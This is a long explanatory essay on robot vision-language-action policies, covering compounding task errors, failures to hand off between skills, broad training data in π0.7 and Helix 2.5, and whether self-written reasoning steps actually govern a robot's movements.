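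A student who entered a contest based on BEHAVIOR-1K saw a large effect of this kind. According to *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, the team's robot succeeded in about 30% of navigation tasks when it replanned at every step and averaged its recent predictions, and in all of them when it carried out 50 movements before replanning. The student thinks frequent replanning gave the policy, which had no memory, more chances to contradict itself. In one case, the robot tried to open a door again when it was already halfway through the doorway. The comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both fit the results.

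Robot arms often meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller pulls the hand towards the position the policy outputs. But the controller can't undo a mistake that changes the scene, such as dropping a potato, so chunks help with drifting movements and do little about these mistakes. The theorems also compare the policy with an expert only on the task that the expert demonstrated. On a new task, the robot may be in an unfamiliar situation from the first step, and its error rate on the demonstrations is then a poor guide to how well it will perform.

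### Ten steps at 95% each

The same problem appears at the level of subtasks. If a task has ten steps and the robot completes each with probability 0.95, it completes all ten with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. To finish 95% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time.

Retries are, in theory, an easier solution. If the robot can repeat a failed step once, it fails that step only when both attempts fail, with probability $0.05^2=0.0025$. Its chance of completing all ten steps is $0.9975^{10}$, or about 97.5%. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that the robot notices every failure and that no failure prevents another attempt. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions does not hold.

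| Retries | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| One, with all the conditions met | 99.75% | 97.5% |
| One, but the robot notices only half its failures | 97.4% | 77% |
| One, but four in five failures would happen again on every attempt | 96.0% | 66% |

The 77% also applies to a robot that notices every failure but can't undo half of them.

All of these conditions are less likely to hold on a new task. A robot that slips on a familiar handle may well grip it on the next try, but one that pulls an unfamiliar handle in the wrong direction will probably do so again, because VLAs tend to fall back on memorised movements, as *Affordance Field Intervention* (2025) also notes. Errors are also harder to detect, because the robot may have no examples of what success looks like for this appliance. An unsuitable movement can also leave the scene in a state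 from which the robot has never learned to continue.

### Skills that work alone and fail in sequence

The arithmetic also treats each step as unaffected by how the last one ended. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, tested this assumption in BEHAVIOR-1K. They trained versions of π0.5 on short segments of demonstrations to produce skills such as moving to an object, picking it up and opening a door. To test a skill in isolation, they reset the simulator to the moment when a demonstrator had begun it. To test the skills in a chain, they used a program that called them one after another, each starting where the last had ended. A VLM regularly checked the camera images, and the program moved on, tried again or changed the plan accordingly.

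When the researchers tested each skill separately, the robot succeeded in 90 of 104 attempts, including 28 of 29 at picking something up, all seven at opening a door and 27 of 35 at moving to an object. When it had to chain the skills together, it completed an average of 19.5% of the steps over 30 rollouts. In the one round that the researchers analysed in detail, it finished one of ten tasks, which was turning on a radio.

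This figure is lower than multiplying the isolated success rates would predict. If a robot succeeded at each step 90 times in 104 and stopped at its first failure, it would complete an average of 44% of a twelve-step task. On the three tasks with twelve steps, the actual figures were 22%, 8% and 0%, even though the program allowed retries. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the tasks use the skills in different proportions and the two tests had different criteria for success.

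Rui and colleagues attribute much of the growth in errors to what they call semantic handoff failures. A skill achieves its own goal but leaves the robot, an object or the camera view in a state from which the next skill can't start. For example, the robot moves to the radio and stops with it in full view but out of reach, or it opens a door and loses sight of the object it needs next. These failures differ from the errors that Ross and Bagnell analysed because they can happen even when neither skill makes a mistake in the states it was trained on. The state in which the first skill normally ends is outside the training distribution of the next.

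The researchers sorted 130 failed attempts by cause. In 35, the robot had stopped too far from its target. In another 37, the target was out of view or the robot had gone to the wrong object. The remaining 58 were failures of execution, such as a grasp that didn't hold or a switch that didn't move. These are the hardest to interpret because either an awkward starting position or a difficult movement could have caused them. The sorting also relied on the vision-language model's explanations. Two of the researchers checked a sample and confirmed 20 of 21 failures, but did not check the causes.

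The researchers then compared two versions of the check on movement. The lenient version only required the robot to reach the right area, and the robot finished none of the ten tasks. The stricter version required the target to be within arm's reach. With this check, the robot made 99 attempts to move to something, up from 74, and completed one task, turning on the radio. One extra success is weak evidence that stricter checks solve the problem, especially since execution failures barely changed (61 with the lenient check and 58 with the stricter one).

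When a robot improvises, the transitions between skills matter at least as much as the skills themselves. People demonstrating a whole task tend to finish each step in a position that suits the next one, and the recording captures that transition. Nobody has recorded the transition from opening this air fryer to picking up a sweet potato. The robot may open the fryer perfectly but finish with its arm blocking the camera's view of the potato, whereas every pick-up in its training data began with a clear view. Rui and colleagues expect that more demonstrations from tidy starting positions would not solve this problem, though they haven't tested that.

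### Losing track and trying again

A policy that receives only the current images has no direct record of its progress. If the air fryer is closed and no potato is in sight, the robot may have finished the task or may not have found the potato yet. The student's robot carried a box to the garage and left without putting it down.

Giving a policy more information about its own motion can create a different problem. In the same contest, the team's early policies predicted the demonstrated movements well but barely moved the robot. They had learned to continue whatever motion the joint positions implied. This works on recordings of a robot already in motion, but not when the robot is standing still. The team fixed this by hiding the joint positions during much of training.

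Drift also occurs on real hardware. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) tested four policies on a two-armed robot and listed drift over long sequences among the four main kinds of failure. Small errors in the estimated positions accumulated, particularly when the robot's view was blocked or it pulled at a slight angle. Drift was most common in ACT, a policy that takes no language input and that they trained separately for each task. When they moved the objects, ACT's average success fell from 48% to 18%, and its attempts to regrasp were unstable. The average for π0, which had broad prior training, fell only from 72% to 67%.

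Some policies do learn to recover from mistakes. After training on 22 household tasks, the student's robot would back away from an object it had failed to grasp, turn and try again. The student says no demonstration showed this. If so, varied data can produce retries that nobody taught. But the account includes no success rate for these retries, and the team's final score in the contest was 1.78%, so the retries can't have saved many tasks.

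### What the final state leaves out

BEHAVIOR-1K's standard score, $Q$, is the share of a task's goal conditions that hold at the end. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu et al., 2026) argues that this score hides the causes of failure and the damage done during the task. The paper studies the two best policies from the 2025 contest, both based on π0.5.

Eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings of the winning policy. Failed grasps affected more tasks than any other problem, often because the robot couldn't grip a flat object such as a book without first sliding it to the edge of the table. The robot also did things in the wrong order, such as filling both hands before opening the cabinet. Sometimes it mixed up whole tasks, as in the wrong-routine failures described earlier, and put a chicken on the shoe rack or a shoe in the fridge.

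To account for damage, Rasouli and colleagues proposed a stricter score:

$$sQ=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,p_i\,h_i$$

$N$ is the number of goal conditions, and $g_i$ is 1 if condition $i$ holds at the end. The factor $p_i$ becomes 0 if the robot leaves the object tipped over, and $h_i$ becomes 0 if the robot drops or mishandles it on the way. Without these two factors, the formula gives $Q$. In one example, the robot puts three appliances in a cabinet but drops the mixer on the way and doesn't close the door. It scores 0.75 on $Q$ and 0.50 on $sQ$.

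Over 20 tasks, the winner's average fell only from 0.256 to 0.239. This small difference is misleading because a robot that drops an object and never recovers it scores zero for that object either way, and the winner mishandled at least one target object on 17 of the 20 tasks. A further score also gives credit for leaving things like tables and chopping boards undisturbed, so a robot earns some points by doing nothing. On a cabbage-cooking task, the winner scored 0.389 on this measure without meeting any of the goals.

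Rasouli and colleagues also reran the winner's published model and got quite different results, with gaps of more than 27% on three tasks. They suspect the cause was small random changes in the simulator's lighting and rendering. If so, differences a person would hardly notice can determine how far a robot gets through a long task, and a result such as finishing one task in ten could easily change on a second run.

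## The view that broader training data will solve the problem

Robots choose the wrong routines and accumulate errors when they leave their training distribution, so an obvious remedy is to widen that distribution. Supporters expect a policy trained on enough different tasks to start recombining its skills without a built-in mechanism for doing so. They have seen language models do this. Ai and colleagues point out that a language model can solve a problem and put the answer in a format the user has just defined, even if its training data never paired the two. They concede that earlier VLAs did little recombining and often struggled even with instructions that were in their training data.

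The view also has some theoretical support, because varied data makes the lookup shortcut harder to use. If the data includes people opening drawers in hundreds of kitchens, with many kinds of handles and during many different tasks, memorising each case becomes harder than learning to adjust the pull to what the camera sees. How much variety this takes is an open question, and the amount may differ between skills.

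An experiment by Physical Intelligence fits this expectation. The company fine-tuned models on the same videos of people doing tasks, but varied how much robot data each model had trained on beforehand. In the model with no such training, the internal representations of human and robot data were quite separate. They overlapped more as the robot data grew and became more varied, and models with more overlap did better on tests of generalisation. So a model's ability to learn from human video depended on robot data from other tasks. But the amount of data and its variety increased together, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

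### How π0.7 uses good and bad recordings

Broad training data varies in quality because some operators are clumsy and robots running earlier models make many mistakes. Engineers usually filter out such recordings, which also discards much of the variety. For π0.7, released in April 2026, Physical Intelligence kept them and added labels describing how well each attempt went. The model's training data includes failed demonstrations, earlier models' attempts at tasks, human corrections of those attempts, videos people filmed from their own viewpoint, and images and text from the web.

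Each training example pairs a stretch of movement with a prompt that can have several parts besides the overall task:

| Part of the prompt | What it describes | How often training omits it | Setting when the robot works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtask text | The next step, such as "open the fridge door" | 30% of the time when there are subgoal images | Supplied by a person or a high-level policy |
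| Subgoal images | How the scene should look shortly afterwards | 75% | Optional |
| Speed | The length of the whole recording, in steps of 10 seconds for most robots | About 19% | Faster than 85% of recordings of the task |
| Quality | A score from 1 to 5 | About 19% | 5 |
| Mistake | Whether the robot made an error in this stretch | About 19% | No |
| Control mode | Whether the movements are for the joints or the hand | Never | Chosen for each task |

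The speed label comes from the recording, while people assign the quality scores and mark the mistakes. A subgoal image is a picture of how the scene should look after the next step. It can show details that are hard to describe, such as where the gripper should hold a fridge handle. During training, most of these images are real frames from later in the same recording. When the robot is working, a separate image model generates them.

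The labels matter because a policy without them learns to reproduce the whole mixture of good and bad attempts. With $m$ for the labels, $o$ for what the robot senses and $\ell$ for the instruction, the policy that fits such data best is

$$\pi(a\mid o,\ell)=\sum_m p(m\mid o,\ell)\,\pi(a\mid o,\ell,m)$$

Each term describes how robots moved in recordings with a particular label, weighted by how common those recordings are. If 40% of recorded attempts to grasp a potato are fumbles, a policy that matches the data perfectly will also fumble about 40% of the time. A policy that averages the attempts can do worse. If half the operators reached around a jar on the left and half on the right, the average of the two paths runs into the jar.

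With the labels in the prompt, the network can learn each term separately, and engineers can request the good one by setting quality to 5 and mistake to "no". The poor recordings are still useful because they show the robot in awkward positions that clean demonstrations rarely reach. Ai and colleagues credit this variety with making the policy more robust. The labels help less if every recorded attempt at a task failed, because the network then has to infer good behaviour from other tasks.

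Randomly omitting parts of the prompt during training lets one network work with whatever parts are available later. It also stops the policy from depending too heavily on the subgoal images. Ai and colleagues include these images in only a quarter of the examples because working out which movement leads from one picture to another is much easier than working it out from an instruction.

Omission also makes it possible to exaggerate the effect of the labels. The action expert starts from random noise and refines it into a movement over five rounds. In each round, it can follow this direction:

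$$\nabla_a\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o,C)+\beta\big(\nabla_a\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o,C)-\nabla_a\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o,C_{\text{uncond}})\big)$$

Here $C$ is the full prompt and $C_{\text{uncond}}$ is the same prompt without the quality, speed and mistake labels. Each gradient $\nabla_a\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to adjust the movement to make it more probable. The difference in brackets is the change that the labels make, and $\beta$ amplifies it. Ai and colleagues set $\beta$ between 1.3 and 2.2 and use this technique, called classifier-free guidance, for tasks that require dexterity.

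To check that the labels work as intended, the researchers trained eight models on recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts. They trained one model with labels and one without on each of four data sets, which contained the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and the full collection. The models with labels kept improving as the data grew, even though its average quality fell. Without labels, adding the poorer recordings could make performance worse. This supports the claim that labels make mixed data usable, but it provides little evidence about new tasks, because every model was trained on laundry folding.

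### What π0.7 does with new requests

Without further training, π0.7 did several short tasks for which nobody had deliberately collected robot data. It pressed down the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a rice cooker, wiped a pair of headphones and spun a desk fan. It did about equally well whether it was given a written instruction or a subgoal image. These are modest examples of improvisation, since each applies a familiar kind of movement to an object or purpose that the data collection did not target.

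Ai and colleagues also tested the robot in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. In 14 scenarios, they gave it three to six instructions in a row, to tidy things away, use the furniture or clean up a spill. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 or its successor, π0.6. It was also better with indirect requests, such as one for the object a person would use to eat soup. The older models handled simple requests like "pick up the spoon", so the improvement was mainly in working out what the words referred to.

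The reversed tasks test for the wrong-routine problem more directly. In the training data, a robot that clears a table puts rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The researchers asked for the opposite with 12 objects, so a robot that fell back on its usual routine would put all of them in the wrong place. π0.7 did much better than the two older models. In a second test, it had to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, though the training data only showed food going the other way. It did well on this test only with subgoal images.

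That second result only partly supports the case for broader robot data. The image model had been trained on a huge number of web images and videos before any robot recordings, and its pictures gave π0.7 a target that the written instruction alone did not reliably convey. Broad data still helped, but much of it was not robot data, and it reached the policy through the image model.

Another set of tests used a different robot. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its laundry data on small, light two-armed robots and none on a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, heavier industrial machines. With subgoal images, π0.7 folded a T-shirt on the UR5e arms in 80% of attempts and made 85.6% progress on average. Ten experienced operators each steered the same arms through three attempts without practice. They had folded shirts with the smaller robots but never with these arms. They succeeded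 80.6% of the time and averaged 90.9% progress. With only about 30 human attempts, their success rate could easily be off by more than ten points, so the two rates are comparable but not necessarily equal.

π0.7 did more than replay the old movements. Operators of the small robots usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, while π0.7 gripped it from directly above on the larger arms, which suited them better. The policy therefore adapted a skill to a new body. The task itself was familiar, however, and the order of the folds was in the data.

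### Removing the most varied fifth of the data

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the data, because π0.7 also differs from the older models in its labels, memory and images. Ai and colleagues therefore trained two more versions, one without the 20% of the robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks and one without a random 20%. Both had the same amount of data, so any difference between them had to come from which recordings were missing.

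The researchers tested both versions on some of the new short tasks, and the version without the varied data did significantly worse on all of them. This is the π0.7 paper's best evidence for the view, because it separates the effect of variety from the effect of quantity, which the experiment with human videos could not do.

The result doesn't show how the variety helped. Data covering many different tasks is more likely to include something close to any particular test task. For a test with a French press, for example, it might include a hand pushing down on a similar pump. Removing the varied data may have taken away general practice at recombining skills, or just a few near matches. Telling these explanations apart would require finding the training tasks most similar to each test task and removing only those. The same difficulty is behind the dispute over how new the air fryer task was.

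Ai and colleagues acknowledge that success rates, often above 90% on tasks in the training data, fall to between 60% and 80% on new tasks or familiar tasks on a new robot. At 70%, a robot given five new requests would complete all of them only about 17% of the time, compared with 59% at 90%. New short tasks are also easier than new long ones. For long tasks such as loading the air fryer, π0.7 needed a person, or a model trained on that person's instructions, to supply each step.

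### New homes and new tasks

In September 2026, the Californian company Figure announced Helix 2.5, a neural network for its humanoid robots. Its breadth comes from Index, a collection of videos of people doing everyday activities. Figure's *Introducing Index* says that each 1,000 hours of video contain 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments, or about one new task every 2.7 hours. The company was then receiving 30 minutes of video every second, a rate of about 43,000 hours a day, which is far more than operators could record by steering robots.

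Figure trained Helix 2.5 from scratch on Index rather than starting from a vision-language model. It then fine-tuned the network for three chores: tidying toys into a basket, folding towels and making beds. It sent robots to 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the fine-tuning data, and that Figure used the same version of the model for a given chore in every home. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole chore, such as putting away all 13 to 15 toys, without a person having to step in for safety.

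Figure reports that the robots succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for an otherwise identical network that received the same fine-tuning but no training on Index. NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行* reports 420 trials, with success rates of 67% for beds, 62% for towels and 40% for toys. The low score for toys is consistent with a high success rate on each toy. If each of 14 toys posed the same independent risk, a robot would need to handle about 94% of them correctly to clear the whole room 40% of the time.

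These are the company's own numbers, and Gulf News notes that they had not been independently peer reviewed. The comparison is well designed, since only the training on Index differed and the evaluators didn't know which model they were scoring. But a network that starts from random values is a weak baseline. Most robot policies start from a vision-language model, and the difference between 9% and 56% doesn't show how much better training on Index is than that. Another of Figure's comparisons comes closer to showing this. The company's previous model, Helix 02, started from a vision-language model and was fine-tuned on data from the place where it was tested. According to Infobae, Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate on the same task with half as much fine-tuning data, in homes it had never visited.

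The main limitation for improvisation is that the three chores were not new. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* points out that the robots had received training for them elsewhere, and that Figure itself says it has not solved general humanoid robotics. "Zero-shot" here means that the robot had no training in that home or with those objects. In an unfamiliar bedroom, things look different and are in different places, so a robot may have to walk around the bed or reach differently, but the job is still to straighten a duvet. Nobody asked Helix 2.5 to do a job it had not trained for, such as covering a sofa with the duvet.

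Figure also reports a scaling law, a regular relation between the amount of data and performance. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the largest amount being eight times the smallest. Each doubling of the data lowered the error in predicting movements by a predictable amount. Figure used the smaller models to forecast the largest model's error before training it, and the forecast was off by only 0.54% of the total range. Such forecasts help in deciding whether to buy more data, but they are poor evidence of improvisation, because a policy can predict recorded movements well by using shortcuts that fail when the request changes. To support the broad-data view, a scaling curve would need to plot success on new tasks.

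WALL-OSS-1.0, a model from November 2026, scored 55.1% over 312 tasks chosen by evaluators, according to its developers. If the developers did not influence the choice, this test guards against flattering examples better than a handful of demonstrations would, and it covers far more tasks than the three in Figure's test. But evaluators can still choose familiar tasks. People asked to think of jobs for a robot often suggest picking up a cup or closing a drawer, so the score measures the range of tasks the model can do more directly than its ability to do new ones.

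### Using a demonstration as the prompt

Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning. The robot version puts a recording of the new task in the prompt, alongside the current camera images, and the policy becomes

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\ell,d)$$

where $d$ is the demonstration and $\theta$ stays fixed. Fine-tuning would instead use $d$ to change $\theta$. For the air fryer, someone would load the potato once and the robot would try to do the same straight away.

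Supporters of broad data think this ability should also come from variety. A network trained on only one task can perform it without using the demonstration in its prompt. With thousands of tasks in training, the demonstration becomes the best clue to which one the person wants. The same reasoning applies to π0.7's labels, which also provide information missing from the scene and the overall instruction.

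Some evidence suggests that examples in the prompt help with unseen tasks. Zhou and colleagues prompted a language model with related demonstrations from the training tasks, so nobody had to show the robot the new task. The model did better on their new simulated tasks than any existing policy, though it had the advantage of being given the objects' true positions.

When the prompt contains a demonstration of the new task, success shows a narrower ability, because a person has already worked out the order of the steps. The robot has to recognise what each step was for and repeat it in a slightly different scene. It could also copy the path of the hand and miss the purpose. A simple way to check is to demonstrate the task with the potato on the left, then move the potato to the right before the robot tries. A policy that passes has learned the task quickly from one example, which would save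 a great deal of work, but a person still has to work out the steps.

### Why companies still fine-tune

Most companies that buy a general-purpose model train it further for each job, which they should not have to do if broad training were enough. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* announced a service that lets customers upload their own recordings, fine-tune the company's latest models and run the results on their robots. The company describes the same cycle across its partners' applications, in which they collect demonstrations, train a model, test it and use the failures to decide what to record next. The failures included a garment that was inside out, an ingredient that would not stay in a scoop and a part that landed in the wrong position.

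These are ordinary variations within a single job, and the remedy was more data about that job. That is hard to reconcile with the hope that a broadly trained robot will improvise when something unexpected happens. Epoch AI, a research institute, calls the lack of demonstrated transfer the main bottleneck. It says most demonstrations show robots fine-tuned for specific tasks in specific settings, and it advises against assuming that a skill transfers unless someone has shown that it does.

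Supporters can reply that businesses fine-tune for reliability, which doesn't show that the underlying model lacks general ability. A 70% success rate on a new task may be a scientific advance and still be useless in a factory. The objection is also weaker for familiar tasks, because π0.7 matched the separate models that Physical Intelligence had specialised through trial and error for espresso making, box assembly and laundry. It was faster than them at folding laundry and building boxes. Broad training may also reduce the amount of fine-tuning. After four days of work with the service, one early customer, the robot maker Almond, had a model that removes rough edges from small parts. But this example comes from a product announcement, and four days of effort on one part is still task-specific training.

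Fine-tuning can also undo some of the breadth a model gained from its earlier training. π0.5 had broad training, but after Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on a single layout, their robot arm nearly always failed when the objects were moved. A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model for one workstation may therefore get a robot that performs its routine reliably but handles new situations no better than one that never had the broad training.

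The objection would weaken if each new generation of models needed less data for jobs outside its training distribution, and eventually needed none. Figure's halving of its fine-tuning data is some evidence of this trend, but it involved a chore the company had already chosen to teach. More convincing evidence would compare how many demonstrations several generations of models needed to reach a fixed success rate on each of the same new jobs.

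## The view that the robot should write out its steps before acting

π0.7 can't load a sweet potato into an air fryer from the overall request alone, but it can if somebody supplies each step. In self-prompting, the robot's own model supplies them. It generates the next instruction, or a few lines of reasoning, and then produces movements with that text in its prompt.

Writing out the steps may help because policies tend to fall back on the most similar request they were trained on. "Load the sweet potato into the air fryer" may have no useful match, but "pick up the sweet potato" does, and so does "open the air fryer", because the robot has opened drawers and cupboards. With self-prompting, the policy still relies on matching, but its instructions are more likely to have a useful match.

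Writing out the steps also lets the policy use what its vision-language model learned from the web. Recipes and videos show that a fryer has to be open before food goes in, even if no robot demonstration does. Predicting movements alone does little to draw on that knowledge, whereas writing the next step uses it directly. Language models already benefit from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which they write intermediate steps before they answer.

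### How one request becomes four

Write $z$ for the intermediate text, with $o$, $\ell$ and $a$ again for what the robot senses, the request and the movements. A self-prompting policy generates the text first and the movements second:

$$\pi_\theta(a,z\mid o,\ell)=\pi_\theta(z\mid o,\ell)\;\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\ell,z)$$

The first factor is the probability of writing the text $z$, given the scene and the request. The second is the probability of the movements, given the scene, the request and $z$. The network learns both factors by imitation, so each stretch of a demonstration needs a text label, such as "open the drawer" for the seconds when the operator was opening it.

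For the air fryer, the loop should go like this:

1. The images show a closed fryer, a potato on the counter and an empty gripper. The model writes "open the air fryer" and generates a chunk of movements towards the handle. It keeps the same text until the fryer is open.
2. The fryer is now open, and the model writes "pick up the sweet potato".
3. Once the potato is in the gripper, it writes "place the sweet potato in the basket".
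4. The potato is in the basket and the gripper is empty, so it writes "close the air fryer".

The request stays the same, but each new step the model writes is close to a skill the robot has practised. If the potato slips out of the gripper in step 3, the next images should lead the model to write "pick up the sweet potato" again, so retrying needs no separate mechanism. The model does need some record of the steps it has already written, since the current images may not show which steps are done.

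The formula is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any policy that outputs both text and movements, even one whose movements don't depend on the text. For such a policy, $\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\ell,z)$ is the same for every $z$, and writing a sensible plan doesn't change what the robot does.

### Describing the scene as well as the steps

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built an influential early version on the open model OpenVLA. Before moving, their policy restated the task, wrote a plan, chose the current subtask and named the movement needed, such as "move left". It then gave the position of the gripper and each object in the camera image. The reasoning is called "embodied" because these positions tie the text to what the robot can see.

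The researchers generated the training text automatically by running other models over 60,000 existing demonstrations, which took seven days. One model described each scene, another located the objects, and a large language model wrote the plans and subtasks. The researchers left the recorded movements unchanged, so they could compare the policy with an OpenVLA model trained on the same demonstrations without the text.

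| What the policy writes | Success, familiar camera angle | Success, new camera angle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 30% |
| Plan and subtasks only | 48% | 48% |
| Full embodied chain-of-thought | 66% | 64% |

The middle row fits poorly with the simplest version of this view, in which the robot mainly needs to know the next step. With the familiar camera angle, writing out the steps added only four points, which is within the margin of error. Most of the gain came from describing movements and locating objects. The tasks were also short, such as putting a mushroom in a pot, so they required little planning. The experiment is good evidence that written reasoning helps with unfamiliar objects and wording, but it provides little evidence about long new sequences.

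### Writing only the next step

Several later systems generate much less text. π0.5 generates just the next subtask, and the same network then produces the movements for it. Black and colleagues leave the original request out of the second factor, which becomes $\pi_\theta(a\mid o,z)$. The request can then affect the movements only through the text, although the policy could still ignore the text and rely on the scene.

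Hi Robot, which Physical Intelligence published shortly before π0.5 in 2025, divides the work between two models. A high-level policy, built from a vision-language model, receives the images, the request and anything the user says during the task. It sends a short command to a separate VLA, which moves the robot. This suits requests with conditions, such as a sandwich without tomato, and corrections made during the task. π0.7 also has a separate high-level policy, but its movement policy receives the overall request as well as the subtask.

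Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, alternates between moving and reasoning in ordinary language at several levels of detail. The company calls this thinking before acting and reports that it makes the robot notably better at splitting multistep tasks into parts and completing them.

### Plans made of movements instead of words

Words leave out much of what a robot has to plan. "Place the carrot on the plate" doesn't specify the path of the arm, the angle of the wrist or the moment to open the gripper. *Coarse-to-Control* (2026) therefore replaces the written step with a rough sketch of the coming movement. The policy first generates a short series of planning tokens (the units in which such models produce output) and then the tokens that move the robot:

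$$z^{\text{plan}}\sim p_\theta(z^{\text{plan}}\mid o,\ell,s),\qquad z^{\text{exec}}\sim p_\theta(z^{\text{exec}}\mid o,\ell,s,z^{\text{plan}})$$

Here $s$ is the state of the robot's own body. To make the training plans, the researchers take the next $H_p$ movements in a demonstration and divide them into $K$ groups of $c=H_p/K$. They add up the motion in each group and keep the gripper's final state:

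$$\bar a_i^{\text{motion}}=\sum_{j=0}^{c-1}a^{\text{motion}}_{t+ic+j}$$

Ten one-centimetre movements to the left, for example, become one coarse step of ten centimetres. Plans and movements use the same set of tokens, so the network doesn't have to translate between them.

On LIBERO, the policy succeeded in 96.5% of attempts without a plan, 97.6% with a plan covering 40 movements and 97.9% with one covering 160. The longest plans added only 0.8 points on the Long suite, compared with 2.8 on the Goal suite, which doesn't fit well with the paper's claim that planning helps most on long tasks with several stages. In SimplerEnv, the policy averaged 83.3% over four tasks, compared with 62.5% for the best listed method that plans in images.

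The results on a real robot support the claim better. The policy averaged 62.5% over four tasks and did best on three, while π0 did better on the shortest. But every method had trained on 50 demonstrations of each task, so none of these tests required improvisation. Planning in movement tokens also lacks two advantages of planning in text, since web pages don't contain movement-token plans and a bystander can't easily correct one.

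### Coaching π0.7 through a new task

Ai and colleagues came closest to testing self-prompting on long tasks that nobody had demonstrated. Their three tasks were loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, tipping eight imitation fries from the fryer onto a plate, and toasting half a bagel in a toaster oven.

The bare request failed, which Ai and colleagues attribute to the length and complexity of the tasks. They don't give a success rate or make clear whether a model was generating subtasks at the time. The failure therefore shows that π0.7 needs help with these tasks, but not that self-prompting was fairly tested.

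Next, a person watched the robot and gave it one instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer" or "pick up the sweet potato". π0.7 could now do the tasks, and it did them better when it also received generated subgoal images. π0.5 and π0.6 performed very poorly with the same kind of coaching, which Ai and colleagues attributed to weaker instruction following.

They then replaced the human coach with a high-level policy, which they made by fine-tuning π0.7 on records of the coaching sessions. This policy takes in the camera images, the overall request and the subtasks so far, and generates the next subtask as a prompt for the movement policy. On five new tasks, the robot did roughly as well as it had with a live coach, and nobody had to steer it to record new movements.

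This is strong evidence that π0.7 could already make the movements and needed the right short instruction at the right moment. The case for self-prompting also requires that a model can work out those instructions for itself. The experiment doesn't test that, because the high-level policy had learned from a person's instructions for the same tasks. The person had broken each job into steps, put them in order, found wording that π0.7 could follow and judged when to move on, and the policy learned to reproduce those decisions.

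This is effectively imitation learning for the high-level policy, which copies a coach's words instead of an operator's movements, and it could fail in the same way. The policy might produce the steps for the air fryer if asked to bake a potato in an ordinary oven. A fairer test would be to train the policy on coaching for four tasks and then give it a fifth.

Coaching is still a promising way to teach a robot, since saying a few short sentences is much easier than steering two arms for five minutes. Ai and colleagues don't report how many coached episodes the high-level policy needed, so the amount of work saved is hard to estimate.

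### Whether the text governs the movements

A robot may write a good plan and act well even if the plan didn't cause the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves performance, and faithful if it reflects how the policy arrived at its action. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the text and check whether the action changes to match. If they overwrite "keep to the lane" with "turn right" in a self-driving model's reasoning, a faithful model will turn right.

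An experiment by Zawalski and colleagues in effect tested whether changing the written reasoning changes the robot's actions. On the three hardest tasks, where their policy had succeeded 32% of the time, they let a person interrupt each attempt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the policy's reasoning to include the correction, and the policy kept the new text for five steps. Success rose to 80%. Policies without written reasoning, which received the correction as part of their instruction, gained less. So the text can change what the robot does, at least when a person who knows the answer improves it.

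Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* that, in LIBERO's Goal suite, reasoning about the wrong object lowered success by 20.8 points, while correct reasoning recovered 47.8 of the points lost to a wrong instruction. The policy's movements therefore depended partly on the written reasoning, but when the instruction was wrong, success stayed well below normal even with correct reasoning. Text should matter most in the Goal suite, because the images there don't reveal the task.

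The policy may use less of the written text than this view requires. According to a summary in *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), the policy in this line of work responded to the names of objects but not to the order of the steps or to spatial terms. This would be a serious weakness in a robot that writes a whole plan and then follows it. It matters less for a robot that writes one subtask at a time, because the order then depends on which text is in the prompt at each moment. However, LIBERO's tasks are short, and a policy trained on longer ones might respond more to order.

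A self-driving model's written reasoning can be only weakly linked to its actions. Foutter and colleagues had a human annotator compare the reasoning of a model called Alpamayo in 200 scenes, before and after it was trained by trial and error to predict better paths. The paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Rewarding good movements therefore does not reliably produce good reasoning.

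The researchers then trained a driving model with a second reward, for reasoning in which each statement fits the image and leads to the next. On artificially edited images of rare situations, it responded to the change 1.6 times as well as a leading existing model. This suggests that training can strengthen the link between reasoning and action. But a model can write a coherent justification and still compute its movements without using it, so, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, consistent text doesn't prove that the text causes the action.

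### Learning from the text without writing it

Written reasoning could also help by changing what the network learns in training, in which case the robot might not need to write anything while it works. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues tested this in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025), using simplified versions of embodied chain-of-thought called ECoT-Lite. One version first learned to write the reasoning, then learned only the movements. Another learned both together, but training often left out the reasoning, so the network could act with or without it.

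The simulated tests used 90 LIBERO tasks, some with moved or extra objects, and the real-robot tests included unfamiliar objects and positions.

| Training | Writes while acting? | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements only | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Reasoning first, then movements | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
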